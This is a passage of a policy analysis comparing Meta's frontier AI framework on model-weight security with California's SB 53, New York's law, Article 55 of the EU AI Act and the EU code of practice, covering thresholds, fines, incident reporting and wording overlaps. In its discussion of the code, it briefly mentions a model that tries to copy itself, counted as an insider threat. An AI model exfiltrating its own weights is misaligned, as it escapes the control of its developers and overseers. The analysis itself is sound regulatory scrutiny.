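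| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Nothing specific to weight security | European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty from 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Name the attackers that security should stop, and protect against them | Summaries of safety documents, if needed to manage the risk | The Commission's AI Office monitors companies that signed | Published July 2025; Meta did not sign |

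SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California does not set a minimum level of weight security, so a developer that describes its security vaguely has only a weak obligation.

California doesn't specifically require Meta's report on each new model to describe weight security, but Meta promised to include this in its framework, and the law requires Meta to comply with that framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance. Meta says that it catalogues its weights centrally and monitors them continuously. The public can't check either claim, but the attorney general could investigate and sue if one turned out to be untrue. Employees who work on catastrophic risk are also legally protected if they report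 certain dangers or violations.

The public might still never hear about a theft. SB 53 treats unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so Meta would probably not have to report a spy who quietly copied Muse Wonder. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries. The absence of any reported theft is therefore weak evidence that Meta's weights are safe.

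New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill. It would have required protections that reduced the risk of unauthorised access "including by sophisticated actors", and it would have required developers to report theft of weights if the theft clearly increased the risk of serious harm. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, though New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. New York's requirements can't be enforced until January 2027, and neither state requires an independent audit of weight security.

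Article 55 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, requires actual protection, which must be "adequate". It applies to the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market, and the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies. An explanatory passage in the Act lists model theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised releases among the dangers that security should address. "Adequate" is no more precise than Meta's own wording, but the Commission decides what it means, subject to the courts, and can demand documents from the company.

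The possible fines are also much larger. Three percent of Meta's 2024 revenue would be about $5 billion, roughly 5,000 times California's maximum for one violation. But the Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, and the public would learn little about Meta's security from a confidential investigation.

Meta's framework most obviously lacks a security goal that identifies the attackers Meta intends to stop. The code of practice would have required one, covering both outsiders and insiders, if Meta had signed its safety chapter. The code treats a model that tries to copy itself as one kind of insider threat. Signatories also have five days to make a first report on a serious security breach involving a model, including the theft of its weights. Most of this information goes to the AI Office, so a signature from Meta would have helped regulators more than the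 public.

The code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model's weights are already public. Meta's comparison with open model A uses the same reasoning, which is sound, since guarding a weaker model achieves little when anyone can download a stronger one. Muse Spark Open would not exempt Muse Wonder, because Meta considers Muse Spark Open less capable.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Refusing was lawful, but Meta must still comply with Article 55 of the Act and demonstrate its compliance in some other way. The Commission has warned that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information.

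### How closely Meta's wording follows these laws

Meta's 2026 promise of baseline protection resembles the wording of SB 53, and other parts of the framework make coincidence unlikely. The resemblance alone could be a coincidence, because any competent security team would consider both insiders and outsiders.

Meta now treats a model as "frontier" if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, counting fine-tuning and other later changes. California's SB 53 uses almost exactly the same threshold and counts the same kinds of later training. Meta also promises to justify changes to its framework, to send authorities summaries of the risk from internal use, and to let employees report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". SB 53 has close equivalents of all three promises, and its wording on employee reports is nearly identical. None of the three promises was in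 Meta's 2025 framework.

Some of the wording also resembles that of the European code that Meta refused to sign. Meta will update its framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if it has good reason to think that something has seriously weakened the framework or the company's compliance with it. The code sets the same test in nearly the same words. The security section of the Muse Spark report refers to "systemic risks" and "post-market monitoring", both standard terms in the AI Act. Meta's change log doesn't mention any of these laws, but its lawyers very probably considered them.

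This suggests that regulation has already changed what Meta says in public. Meta replaced its 2025 framework more than three months after SB 53 took effect. The 2025 framework promised protection against hacking and exfiltration but did not mention insiders or tampering. The new text fits the law much better than the old text, which was a poor fit if the law already applied to Meta in January.

The fit is imperfect in one respect, because California's law requires a company to describe how it secures *unreleased* weights, and Meta's baseline doesn't clearly cover models that it keeps entirely in-house. The inventory described in the Muse Spark report seems to cover them, since it tracks weights from inception, but Meta would meet the requirement more clearly if it described the inventory in the framework.

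Meta commits to protecting critical models only as far as is feasible and commercially practicable. This limit could create more legal risk in Europe than in California, where a company that discloses such a limit can argue that it followed its own framework by doing what was practicable. Article 55 of the EU AI Act has no explicit exception for commercial practicability. If Meta put a critical model on the EU market and someone stole the weights, the Commission could accept that better protection was too expensive and still find Meta's security inadequate.
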